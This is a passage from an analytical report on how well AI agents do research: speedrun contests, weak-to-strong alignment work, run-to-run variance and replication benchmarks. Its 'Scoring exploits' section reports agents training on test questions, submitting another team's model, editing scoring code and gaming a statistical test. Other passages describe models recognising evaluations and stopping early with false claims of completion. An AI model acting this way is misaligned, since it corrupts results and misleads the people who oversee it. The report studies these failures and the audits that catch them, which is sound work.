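The NanoGPT speedrun provides part of that missing comparison. It is a public contest to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a held-out loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 processors. In April 2026, METR (2026) classified the 77 records that 36 people had set since May 2024 by the source of their ideas. Together, the records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing work made it a further 3.0 times faster, and ideas invented in the contest a further 1.6 times. One of those inventions, an optimiser called Muon, was later used in large commercial models, so a small contest can produce methods that are useful at full scale.

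The official history credits four of the 77 records to an AI agent and a human together. METR rated all four as shallow to moderate, and none as an original invention. One agent noticed that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting, which people had missed for months. These ratings don't show that agents have shallower ideas than people, because there are only four and most recent human records were similar. METR also didn't know how closely people had directed the agents, how many attempts had failed, or how much computing the agents had used.

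Two groups then ran agents on the contest. Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models, did so in May, in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), and again in August, in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. Both times it used a track where only the optimiser and related settings can change, and the goal is to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps. METR's July experiment used the original track, where the score is time.

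| Experiment | Conditions | Starting point | Best result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect, May | Two weeks, about 14,000 processor-hours, access to other people's submissions | The track's standard program | 2,930 steps (Claude Opus 4.7) | 2,990 steps |
| METR, July | Up to $10,000 and five days per run | The record from March 2026 | About 1.5% less time (Claude Opus 4.8) | About $2,500 of labour per 1% |
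| Prime Intellect, August | No internet, eight processors, up to about nine days | 3,290 steps | 2,726 steps (Claude Fable 5) | 2,600 steps |

In May the agents beat the human record, but with a lot of human help. Their best programs relied on techniques that other contestants had just published. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, the agents failed to improve on the baseline. Staff also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress. In one run, Claude stopped to ask for instructions so often that it was idle for about 22 hours.

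The August experiment withheld the published techniques, so the agents had to find everything themselves, apart from what they had learned in training. Across 153 runs of 18 models, Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap between the baseline and the best human claim, and Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6%. GPT-5.5 closed only 8.1%, finishing at 3,234 steps. In May it had reached 2,950 steps with other people's ideas, a partner model's notes and far more time. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the runs. Nearly all the models found similar ideas, and the better models tested them more carefully.

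METR's agents had much less room to improve the program they started from, because people had already been optimising it for almost two years. Claude Opus 4.8's changes were worth roughly 2% by its own measurements and about 1.5% when METR reran the final program many times. The contest's maintainer judged that about 60% of that gain, or 0.9%, came from changes worth accepting. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also appeared to make progress, but all of it disappeared when METR repeated the runs.

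Claude Opus 4.8 also took part in Prime Intellect's August experiment, where it closed 39.4% of the gap and cut the number of steps by about 8%. The two tracks measure different things, but the contrast fits the apple-picking model. Agents can quickly recover a large share of what people have already found, but they add much less at the edge of current knowledge.

### How the accounting changes the result

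METR also expressed its result as an expenditure horizon, the amount of money at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that amount. To estimate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two leading contestants and had a language model estimate the work behind each record. It settled on about 16 hours of labour for each 1% improvement in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. On that basis, the horizon was $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5.

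Those figures depend heavily on the assumption that 1% costs $2,500 of human labour. If it costs $1,000, the horizon for Claude Opus 4.8 falls to $120. If it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. A tenfold change in the assumption changes the result by a factor of 120, because the agent's gains come quickly at first and then almost stop. The human estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. It leaves out the research behind the papers that contestants borrowed from. One contestant had also spent around 500 hours over a year thinking and talking about ideas, and he didn't assign that time to any particular record. The ranking of the two models depends on the estimate too. At $1,000 per 1%, the horizon for GPT-5.5 is $160, slightly above the $120 for Claude Opus 4.8.

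METR's agents also ran many experiments on four machines they could use at any time, and these experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a more efficient set-up would lower the cost but probably wouldn't increase the largest gain by much.

Both the starting point and the training data can distort such results. When METR started agents from a much older record, it found signs that the models had seen later solutions in training. Developers may also have trained their models on this contest. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't said whether they did.

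### Scoring exploits

Some agents improved the score by breaking the rules. On PostTrainBench, Rank and colleagues found that some agents had trained their models on the test questions and one had submitted somebody else's finished model. In an early version of the experiment, an agent changed the scoring software. The researchers banned these shortcuts in the instructions and had a language model audit each run. If the auditor found a violation, the run got the score of the untrained base model.

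Rank and colleagues' audit of the agents they added later produced 23 flags for five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, the top scorer, had the most, with 12 in 84 runs. They suggest that more capable agents are better at finding exploits. That is plausible, but Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second and had no flags, so training and behavioral tendencies may matter as much as capability. The auditor can also miss violations or report false ones. The headline result of 89% on function calling is therefore sound only if the auditor correctly cleared that run, and the agent that reached it had runs with the same kind of violation on three of the four base models.

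Other exploits break no explicit rule. Some agents on the NanoGPT speedrun tuned their programs so closely to the exact loss target that the contest's maintainer rejected the changes as brittle, although he thought some of the underlying techniques were reasonable. Lyu and colleagues found that agents could beat the best human methods on some tasks by making the model larger, so they capped its size. They also ran two automated search methods that could see the scores for only two of a task's three settings. The scores in those two held steady or rose, while the score in the hidden one fell, since a long search against a fixed score tends to exploit features specific to that score.

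Evaluators can make exploits harder by not letting the agent control the scoring. In Prime Intellect's August experiment, a record counted only if the average loss over eight runs, with seeds the agent couldn't change, beat the target by a set margin. The chance of passing that test by luck alone was about one in a thousand. Prime Intellect added these rules after earlier agents had abused the statistical test by choosing how many runs to count. A second model then audited the new runs every hour, and Prime Intellect switched it off after hundreds of reports found no cheating.

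All these defences have drawbacks. Hidden settings and repeated runs take more computing, and a narrow limit on what an agent may edit can rule out good ideas. To address the second problem, Lyu and colleagues made each limit just wide enough to reproduce all the strong human methods, but this still excludes ideas that need changes elsewhere in the program.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

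The most striking case of AI outperforming human researchers comes from AI safety research. If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them with feedback that is sometimes wrong. Researchers study this problem by having a small, weak model supervise a larger one, hoping the larger model will learn the intended task rather than the small model's mistakes.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to AI agents that proposed ideas, ran experiments and used the results to choose the next ones. The score was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

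PGR = (*student* − *teacher*) / (*ceiling* − *teacher*)

The student is the strong model after it learns from the weak one, the teacher. The ceiling is the strong model's score when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 64.6% has a PGR of 0.23, and one that scores 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two researchers spent seven days refining four promising published methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five further days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000 for the agents and the training runs. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they worked 112 hours in total, about a seventh of the agents' hours. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, their time would have cost $16,800, so the agents achieved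 a much higher PGR for about the same money.

The human baseline was only two people working for a week. Anthropic plots the agents' progress from the human score, so the agents worked after the people did. The experiment also used one pair of small models, with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, on a dataset of chat answers. An agent that can run hundreds of experiments on one pair of models may find a method that works on that pair and few others.

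Anthropic then tried the method on a production model, Claude Sonnet. *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production*, a brief third-party summary, reports an improvement of 0.5 points, which wasn't statistically significant. The summary is a weak source, but a near-zero gain is plausible. The method may have fitted the quirks of the small models, or the production model may have had less of a gap left to close. One failed transfer isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Either way, a laboratory can't use the 0.97 result to predict how much the method would improve its production models.

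The problem's purpose also limits what its score can show. Researchers care about weak supervision because one day nobody may have the right answers. In this case the researchers had them and could compute a PGR after every experiment, which is why the agents could improve so quickly. An agent working on the real problem would have no PGR to guide it, because nobody would have the answers needed to compute one.

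In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that the remaining question was whether agents could choose good research directions. He thought people's only meaningful role in this study was to propose the directions, and that agents able to do this well would eliminate that role.

### Reducing several alignment failures at once

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a task closer to what a laboratory needs. The agents tried to fix ten ways a model can misbehave, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). For each failure, the agents proposed training methods and data and tried to improve several public safety benchmarks at once, while largely preserving the model's general ability.

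The main score in this August 2026 study is the share of safety headroom a method closes, where headroom is the distance between the original model's score and a perfect score. A method that raises a model from 70 to 91 out of 100 closes 70% of the headroom. The extra conditions make this harder to exploit than a single score. For example, an agent can make a model safe by having it refuse every request, but the model's general ability would then collapse.

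Chen and colleagues reported that the strongest methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted. The best method for reducing deception also made the model safer in a separate audit of multi-turn conversations, and it still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. It achieved more of the possible improvement than experienced researchers' ideas did. The checks on unseen tests and larger models are the more important part of the result, because the weak-to-strong method apparently failed to transfer to a production model. However, a factor of 4.5 is small compared with the gap between research models and the largest ones.

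A model may behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it, which is a problem for safety benchmarks but not for mathematics benchmarks. METR's *Notes* describe a study of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests in which recent models were increasingly able to tell the two apart, often by noticing that the situation looked fake. If training teaches a model to behave well only in situations like the tests, its scores will rise while its behaviour elsewhere stays the same. The audit gives some protection against this, but only as long as the model doesn't recognise that the audit is also a test.

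### What a fixed target leaves out

These results are good evidence that agents can do engineering and search against a fixed target. They can write and debug training code, run thousands of experiments, and combine and tune known techniques, for days at a time. The best ones can also rediscover, without looking it up, much of what a skilled community has found on a small, well-defined problem. Prime Intellect's August runs suggest that this ability is improving quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 closed 39.4% of the gap, Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6% of the same gap, and Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7%.

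METR gives unusually explicit criteria for choosing problems for this kind of test. A problem should have one well-defined score, progress on it should come in regular steps rather than rare breakthroughs, and improvements should be easy to check. It should also resemble frontier research, but METR warns that the other criteria simplify the problem and could make agents look more useful than they are. A question answered by one breakthrough after months of failure would make a poor test, even if it were important to a laboratory.

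Kirgis and colleagues point out that agents can't choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question or recognise a dead end just by improving a score. The benchmark's designers have done most of this before the agent begins. In MLS-Bench, for example, they had already picked the component worth improving, found the best rival methods and confirmed that the small-scale test ranked them correctly. Kirgis and colleagues instead tested agents on whole research questions, with experts as judges.

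Lyu and colleagues let the agents make one of these decisions themselves. On five tasks about pre-training language models, agents normally got three full tests with a model of 345 million parameters. In the new version, they could divide the computing for two of those tests as they liked among up to 20 runs, with models as small as 51 million parameters. This gave them strictly more options, but their results generally got worse. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of its budget, while Claude Opus 4.6 used much more and did worse than before.

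These tests also leave out some of the most valuable research because frontier-scale runs are expensive. But METR expects other parts of frontier research to be cheap to check, including making post-training more efficient and serving a finished model with less computing power. Agents that are good at improving a score could already be useful there.

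## Random variation, and small experiments as a guide to large runs

An automatic score shows which of two runs did better, but part of the difference is always luck. For this reason, two models' gains on the NanoGPT speedrun disappeared when METR repeated their runs. The more the results of identical runs vary, the more times researchers have to repeat an experiment. Frontier-scale runs are too expensive to repeat enough times, so developers have to predict their results from smaller runs.

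### How much identical runs differ

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, summarises earlier work on random variation in machine learning. Henderson and colleagues found in 2018 that randomness in deep reinforcement learning made reported improvements hard to interpret. In 2020, Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned one pretrained model 2,100 times, changing only the seed, and got substantially different results. In 2021, Bouthillier and colleagues found that the choice of data, starting values and training settings could change the outcome of a benchmark comparison. Agarwal and colleagues found that comparisons based on a few runs per task were unreliable.

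*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured random variation in pre-training directly by training a model with 300 million parameters five times. The final losses had a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 0.0082. It was 0.0076 when only the starting parameters varied and 0.0072 when only the order of the data varied. Holding one source of randomness fixed removed little of the variation, because a small disturbance from either source is enough to change a run's result. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the differences between the three figures mean little.

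In the same experiment, results can vary little between random seeds on one measure and much more on another. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a language model learns better if it trains on artificial sequences before ordinary text. With three seeds at 3 billion parameters, the average gain on a set of benchmarks was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. A team that ran only one seed could have reported that the method helped or harmed grammar, depending on the seed.

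Researchers can measure this noise by rerunning an unchanged training recipe. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) did this for fine-tuning and found that the variance between training runs was about twice the sampling variance, which comes from having a limited number of test questions. Many papers give error bars that cover only the sampling variance, so they leave out the larger of the two.

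Scores on agent benchmarks also vary by chance because the agent behaves differently each time it attempts a task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified. They tested three open models with two sets of agent software and two temperature settings (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token), and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times over all 500 tasks. Within a combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model deterministic, didn't help, because rounding and the way servers group requests still vary.

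In one example, two runs of the same model on a bug in Django, a web framework, began with the same 93 tokens. At the 94th, one run wrote that it would "search" for the relevant code, and the other that it would "check" the code. The first run looked in a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The second looked through the whole directory and succeeded.

Averaging over many tasks hides much of the random variation between runs. An agent in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work in business software, scored 0.80 on one task in one run and 0.10 on the same task in another. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents make programs faster, an agent's reward on a given task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average, but its overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.6 to 3.9 points. The same agents came first, second and last in all three rounds, and only the others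 swapped places. One round was enough to identify the best and worst agents, but not to rank similar ones.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a laboratory trains methods A and B *n* times each and compares their average losses. Let σ be the standard deviation between seeds and δ the true difference between the methods. Each average has a variance of σ²/*n*, so the difference between the two has a variance of 2σ²/*n*. The laboratory wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For that, δ has to be 1.96 + 0.84 times the standard deviation of the measured difference, where 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80%. Solving for *n* gives

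*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(σ/δ)²

or about 15.7(σ/δ)². If the true difference equals the spread between seeds, the laboratory needs about 16 runs of each method. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs.

In the earlier example, A finished with a loss of 2.33 and B with 2.31, a gap of 0.02. If that were the true gap and the spread were 0.0082, as in the 300-million-parameter model, three runs of each would be enough. A true gap of 0.0082 would require 16 runs of each, and a gap of 0.0041 would require 63. These figures are slightly too low because the formula assumes that the laboratory already knows the spread.

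Three runs of a small model cost very little, but a frontier-scale run costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million hours on H100 processors and cost about $490 million, though it had to rely on vague public statements from xAI. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts the cost of GPT-6 Astra at $500 million to $1 billion, assuming 100,000 processors running for 90 to 120 days at $2.50 to $3.50 per processor-hour. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that cost, and Infobae gives no source for the duration. The number of processors is better supported. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 processors.

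At $490 million a run, comparing A with B at full size would cost:

| True difference, relative to the spread between seeds | Runs of each method | Total runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the spread | 4 | 8 | $3.9 billion |
| Equal to the spread | 16 | 32 | $15.7 billion |
| Half the spread | 63 | 126 | $61.7 billion |
| A quarter of the spread | 251 | 502 | $246 billion |

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. The 32 runs in the second row would take almost a third of that. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which would pay for about 20 of the runs. Time is an even harder limit, because 32 runs in a row would take 8 to 10.5 years if each occupied 100,000 processors for 90 to 120 days.

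A laboratory couldn't find the money by giving up its other research either. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and only about $500 million of it on the final runs of released models. The whole budget would have paid for those runs about ten times. Final runs also took a small share at two Chinese developers, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Most of the rest pays for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

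Results may vary less between seeds in very large models, in which case a laboratory would need fewer runs to detect the same difference. But the laboratory could measure that variation only by repeating a very large run. Waiting for cheaper computing may not help, since Epoch AI found that the cost of frontier runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016.

Test suites are a poor fit for training code. In *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025) argue that researchers should write more tests, but concede that training code is expensive and slow to test, often has no clearly defined correct output, and can give different results each time. They found few test folders in the code published with papers at three leading conferences.

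Researchers who train medium-sized models often don't repeat their runs. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) cites two papers from the same year that compared methods at 1 to 8 billion parameters with one run per method. Its own experiments used three seeds at sizes up to 3.1 billion, and one of those runs diverged, meaning that training broke down. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) describes retraining every variant at every size as computationally prohibitive, so it uses three runs only for a small setting. The 95% confidence interval for an average of three runs extends 2.5 standard deviations to either side, so three runs can confirm only fairly large effects.

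### Picking the best of many ideas

Laboratories usually test many ideas and keep the one with the best score, which makes random variation more misleading. Suppose a team tries 100 changes to a training method. The true gains on some benchmark average zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The measured gains then have a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.3²), or about 0.316 points. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring change will typically appear to gain about 0.8 points.

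A tenth of the variance in the measurements comes from real differences between the ideas (0.1² divided by 0.316²). The winner's expected true gain is therefore a tenth of its apparent gain, or about 0.08 points, and it has roughly a one in five chance of doing harm. The best of the 100 ideas has a true gain of about 0.25 points on average, but the team has probably discarded it.

Retesting the winner with a new seed would reveal most of the exaggeration, since the expected second score is only 0.08. But the second score also has noise of 0.3, so a single retest can't distinguish a gain of 0.08 from no gain.

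The example depends on the true gains following a bell curve. If a few ideas are far better than the rest, the search works much better, because an idea worth 2 points would stand out even in one noisy run. The example fits tuning a mature method, where most remaining gains are small.

Statisticians require stronger evidence for each result when a study makes more comparisons. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* tested two values of one setting at three training lengths, which makes six comparisons. One value made the loss worse with every seed at all three lengths, but the result remained statistically significant at only two of them after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of comparisons. This correction works only if researchers count everything they tried, and those who report one successful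 method rarely say how many others they dropped.

### Gains that came from a weak baseline

Running more seeds doesn't fix an unfair comparison. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) re-tested ten alternatives to AdamW, long the standard optimiser for language models. Papers proposing new optimisers had mostly claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times, and one had claimed 3. A speedup of 2 means reaching the same loss with half as much training. When Wen and colleagues carefully tuned every optimiser, including AdamW, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW.

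Much of the difference came from the learning rate, which sets the size of the parameter updates. At least five papers had taken their AdamW baseline from the recipe for GPT-3, and Wen and colleagues made that recipe up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters by changing only the learning rate. A new optimiser compared with this baseline could therefore appear twice as fast without being any better than AdamW. Giving every optimiser the same settings isn't fair either, because the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, a similar optimiser. Schmidt and colleagues had similarly found in 2021 that unequal tuning could account for most of the speedups that papers claimed for an earlier generation of optimisers.

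Carefully tuned comparisons can still disagree. Semenov and colleagues ran a similar comparison at about the same time and found that two variants of AdamW, Mars and AdEMAMix, beat Muon, the optimiser from the NanoGPT speedrun. Wen and colleagues found that Muon beat Mars. They think most of the disagreement comes from batch size, the amount of text the model sees before each update. They used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, which suited their 128 processors, while Semenov and colleagues' most thorough experiments used 20,000 or 100,000, which suit a handful of processors. This is one side's explanation, but if it is right, both rankings are correct for the hardware used, and neither shows which optimiser a laboratory with 100,000 processors should use.

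Code that looks correct can still produce an unfair comparison. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment on whether removing part of a network changed how much it gained from a particular way of preparing its data. The researchers gave the full and reduced networks the same seed, which should have given their shared parts the same starting values. But the reduced network drew its random numbers in a different order, so 53 of the 140 shared parameter blocks started out different. When the researchers copied the starting values across, the estimated effect went from −0.69 to +0.07, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

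### Predicting a large run from small ones

Developers use three main methods to infer how a large run will behave: scaling laws, transfer of training settings, and staged scale-ups.

A scaling law is an equation fitted to the results of many small runs. A widely used form is *L* = *E* + *a*/*N*^α + *b*/*D*^β, where *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The small runs determine the other values, including *E*, the loss that would remain however large *N* and *D* became. The developer then puts in a larger *N* and *D* to predict the loss of a larger run before doing it.

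Predictions from small runs can be very accurate. *ArchSpace* (2026) fitted a scaling law to runs of at most about 10 tokens per parameter, then trained a model with about a billion parameters on 130 tokens per parameter. The law predicted the final losses with an average error of about 1%. For a second design, which reused the first design's settings without tuning, the error was under 0.6%.

This accuracy is enough for planning a budget but not for choosing between similar methods. *ArchSpace* compared recipes that all finished within 1% of the lowest loss, a spread about as small as the law's average error. On a loss of 2.3, 1% is 0.023, slightly more than the gap between A and B. Because the law always predicted too high a loss, part of the error would cancel in a comparison, but probably not all. The recipe with the lowest loss also didn't have the best benchmark score, so even a perfect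 prediction of the loss could have led a developer to the wrong recipe.

A developer also has to choose the settings for the large run, and the best learning rate for a small model is usually wrong for a large one. Theoretical rules for rescaling settings exist, and Wen and colleagues write that developers of large models now commonly fit a power law to the best settings at several small sizes and extrapolate from it. They did this themselves, tuning fully at sizes up to half a billion parameters to predict settings for 1.2 billion. They also report that Semenov and colleagues carried learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002 over from smaller models to one with 720 million parameters, while Wen and colleagues' own searches at 520 million usually gave 0.004 to 0.008. If the transferred rates were too low, they could have made a good optimiser look bad.

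In a staged scale-up, developers try many changes on a small model, then test the successful ones together on a larger model. For *Apertus* (2025), an open language model, the developers tried new components on a well-tuned baseline with 1.5 billion parameters. They then combined the successful changes in a model with 3 billion parameters and trained it on 100 billion tokens. It reached the same loss as the baseline with 30% to 40% fewer tokens, so they adopted the combination for the final model.

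Changes need to be tested together because their gains overlap. Two improvements may fix the same weakness, in which case the second adds less. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured several well-known improvements one at a time on a small model. Multiplying the separate gains implied that a model with all the improvements would need 21.7 times less computing than an older kind of network to reach the same loss. When the researchers combined the improvements in one model, the gain was 7.9 times.

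Gains can also shrink as models grow. In Wen and colleagues' tests, the best optimisers were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Muon was best when models trained on relatively little data, but two other optimisers overtook it with eight times as much. Stopping runs early to save money can also mislead, because two loss curves can cross several times near the end of training, when the learning rate falls.

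A small difference in how fast two methods improve with scale can reverse a result. Suppose that the part of A's loss above the floor *E* is 1.00 in a small model and falls by 20% each time the model grows tenfold, while B's starts at 0.97 and falls by 18%. B is ahead by 0.03 in the small model and by 0.005 at ten times the size, but behind by 0.012 at a hundred times the size. A laboratory that tested only the two smaller sizes would find B ahead at both. The only warning sign would be B's shrinking lead, which random variation could hide because the lead at the second size is so small.

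Little public evidence exists on how often this happens at full size. Moonshot used a variant of Muon to train its large model Kimi K2, while Apertus used AdEMAMix, which had beaten Muon in Semenov and colleagues' tests. We can't tell from the finished models which optimizer was better, because the models differ in almost everything else too.

Large runs can also disappoint. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 was pre-trained on more data than any model before it, yet reviewers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked improvements other labs had found in small experiments, but outsiders can't test that. Transformer also quotes Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas as saying that labs want to be sure they have "algorithmically got the right thing" before committing to a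 large run.

### Large effects, cheap repeats and more controls

Some improvements are so large that one run is enough to detect them. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs of each agent, and a 1-point gain about 36, but that a 10-point gain usually shows up in a single run. Training experiments can also produce differences this large. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared two ways of training a half-billion-parameter model, with three seeds for each, and found gaps 7 to 12 times the spread between seeds. If a change to a frontier-scale run had an effect this large, the laboratory would see it at once. Most changes to a mature training recipe have much smaller effects, and a very large gain in a small experiment can also indicate a bug or a poorly tuned baseline.

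Small runs take little enough compute to repeat, so their results are nearly as easy to check as ordinary code. A team can run 16 copies of a small model overnight and get a reliable answer, but only about the small model. If one method's advantage over another disappears at a hundred times the size, the 16 copies won't reveal that.

Agents may also be more willing than people to do tedious checks. Researchers have a strong incentive to tune their own method and little to tune its rivals, and an agent could give each the same attention with almost no human labour. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) comes close to this. Its researchers gave a language model the results of all earlier trials and had it propose new settings for the ordinary baseline and a control as well as for the method under test. In one part of the study, it tuned eight settings at once. The new method's standard recipe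 restarted the optimiser partway through training, but this made the control worse, so the researchers let the control run without a restart, a step that a team in a hurry could easily have skipped.

More runs help only if the agent spends them well. With the same spreads as in the example of 100 ideas, an agent that can afford 10,000 small runs could divide them in several ways:

| Ideas tried | Runs per idea | Apparent gain of the winner | Expected true gain |
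|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.22 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

Trying 10,000 ideas once each yields half the true gain of either alternative but by far the highest apparent gain. An agent rewarded for its best measured score would therefore learn to try as many ideas as possible once each, and its results would look better as they became less reliable. Developers can prevent this by rewarding only the score from a fresh set of runs with new seeds, much as Prime Intellect did when it required eight runs for a record.

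The labour that agents save is also only a small part of the cost of checking a large run. A person can write the instructions for 32 identical runs in an afternoon, and an agent could do it in minutes, but the runs would still cost $15.7 billion.

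## Replicating published papers

Checking whether training method B beats method A is easier when somebody has already published the answer. If a paper reports a loss of 2.31 for B and 2.33 for A, a team repeating the work has both the question and the numbers to compare against. Replication is therefore harder to check than ordinary coding, where tests can show whether a program works, but easier to check than open research, where nobody knows the result in advance.

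A published result is a less conclusive check on a replication than a test suite is on code. The team has to build both methods as the paper describes them, train them on the right data and measure them in the same way. Even if it does all of this, random variation between seeds can make it miss the published gap. It could instead match the published numbers with a different method, or by copying them from the paper. Papers also leave out details that a replicator needs. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites Raff, who in 2019 reported reproducing 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the original code.

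### How PaperBench grades an attempt

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) breaks replication into thousands of small checks. It uses 20 papers that the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) selected for special presentation. The agent gets a paper and some clarifications from its researchers, and has to write all the code from scratch. It may search the web but may not look at the original code. It must also supply a script that regenerates the results. The graders run this script on a fresh machine, which helps them distinguish numbers the code produced from numbers the agent typed in.

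Each paper has a rubric, which one of its researchers helped to write over several weeks. The rubric is a tree, with the whole replication at the top, the paper's main contributions below it, and single pass-or-fail requirements at the ends of the branches. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these requirements, each small enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. Some concern whether the code is correct, others whether the script ran a particular experiment, and others whether the result matches the paper. The agent doesn't see the rubric.

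The score of each branch is the average of the scores below it, weighted by importance rather than difficulty. Suppose a paper has two contributions with weights of 3 and 1. For the first, the agent writes correct code (weight 1) and runs it (weight 1), but the result doesn't match (weight 2), so the branch scores 50%. The agent never starts on the second. The attempt scores (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0)/4, or 37.5%, even though the agent reproduced no results. A PaperBench score therefore measures progress through the work, not the share of findings that an agent confirmed.

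An expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt, so a language model does it instead. The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, grades each requirement separately using the paper, the rubric and the ten most relevant files, and costs about $66 per attempt. Starace and colleagues tested it on human-graded attempts at five papers, where it got an F1 score of 0.83. F1 combines precision (the share of the judge's passes that the human graders also passed) with recall (the share of the human graders' passes that the judge also passed). Random guessing scored 0.49, and OpenAI's o1 scored 0.84 but cost $830 per attempt.

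The judge's grades differed from people's on about one requirement in six. If these errors were random, a worthless attempt would score about 17%. Four of the six agents in the main experiment scored 6% or less, so the judge evidently grades very poor work accurately, and its errors probably concern attempts that look plausible. An attempt with no script also gets zero automatically on everything except its code. The judge's errors will matter more as agents improve and more of their attempts look plausible.

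### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The best agent in the main experiment of April 2025 used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and averaged 21.0%, while OpenAI's o1 averaged 13.2%. Most of the models stopped early, either claiming to have finished or reporting a problem they couldn't solve. When Starace and colleagues removed the option to stop early, o1's average rose to 24.4%. The agents' scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes out of an allowed 12 hours, which suggests that few attempted the experiments at anything near full size.

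Eight people who had a doctorate in machine learning, or were studying for one, also attempted some of the papers. On three papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. The model was ahead at first, but its score mostly stopped rising after an hour, and the people overtook it after a day. The comparison favoured the people, because o1's figure was an average rather than the best of three attempts. The people still fell far short of full marks, and Starace and colleagues don't expect the original code to get them either, because it is often incomplete or has bugs.

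The most recent scores for all 20 papers are from April 2026. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports that a system called AiScientist scored 33.7% with the model GLM-5 and 30.5% with Gemini 3 Flash. The same models scored 22.6% and 20.6% with the simple agent software from the original study. These scores can't be compared directly with the human score of 41.4%, which covers three papers. They probably also understate what the leading systems could do, because neither model was the strongest available at the time. Such results are rare partly because grading is expensive, since a full evaluation costs about $832 in that set-up.

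### Checking one claim at a time

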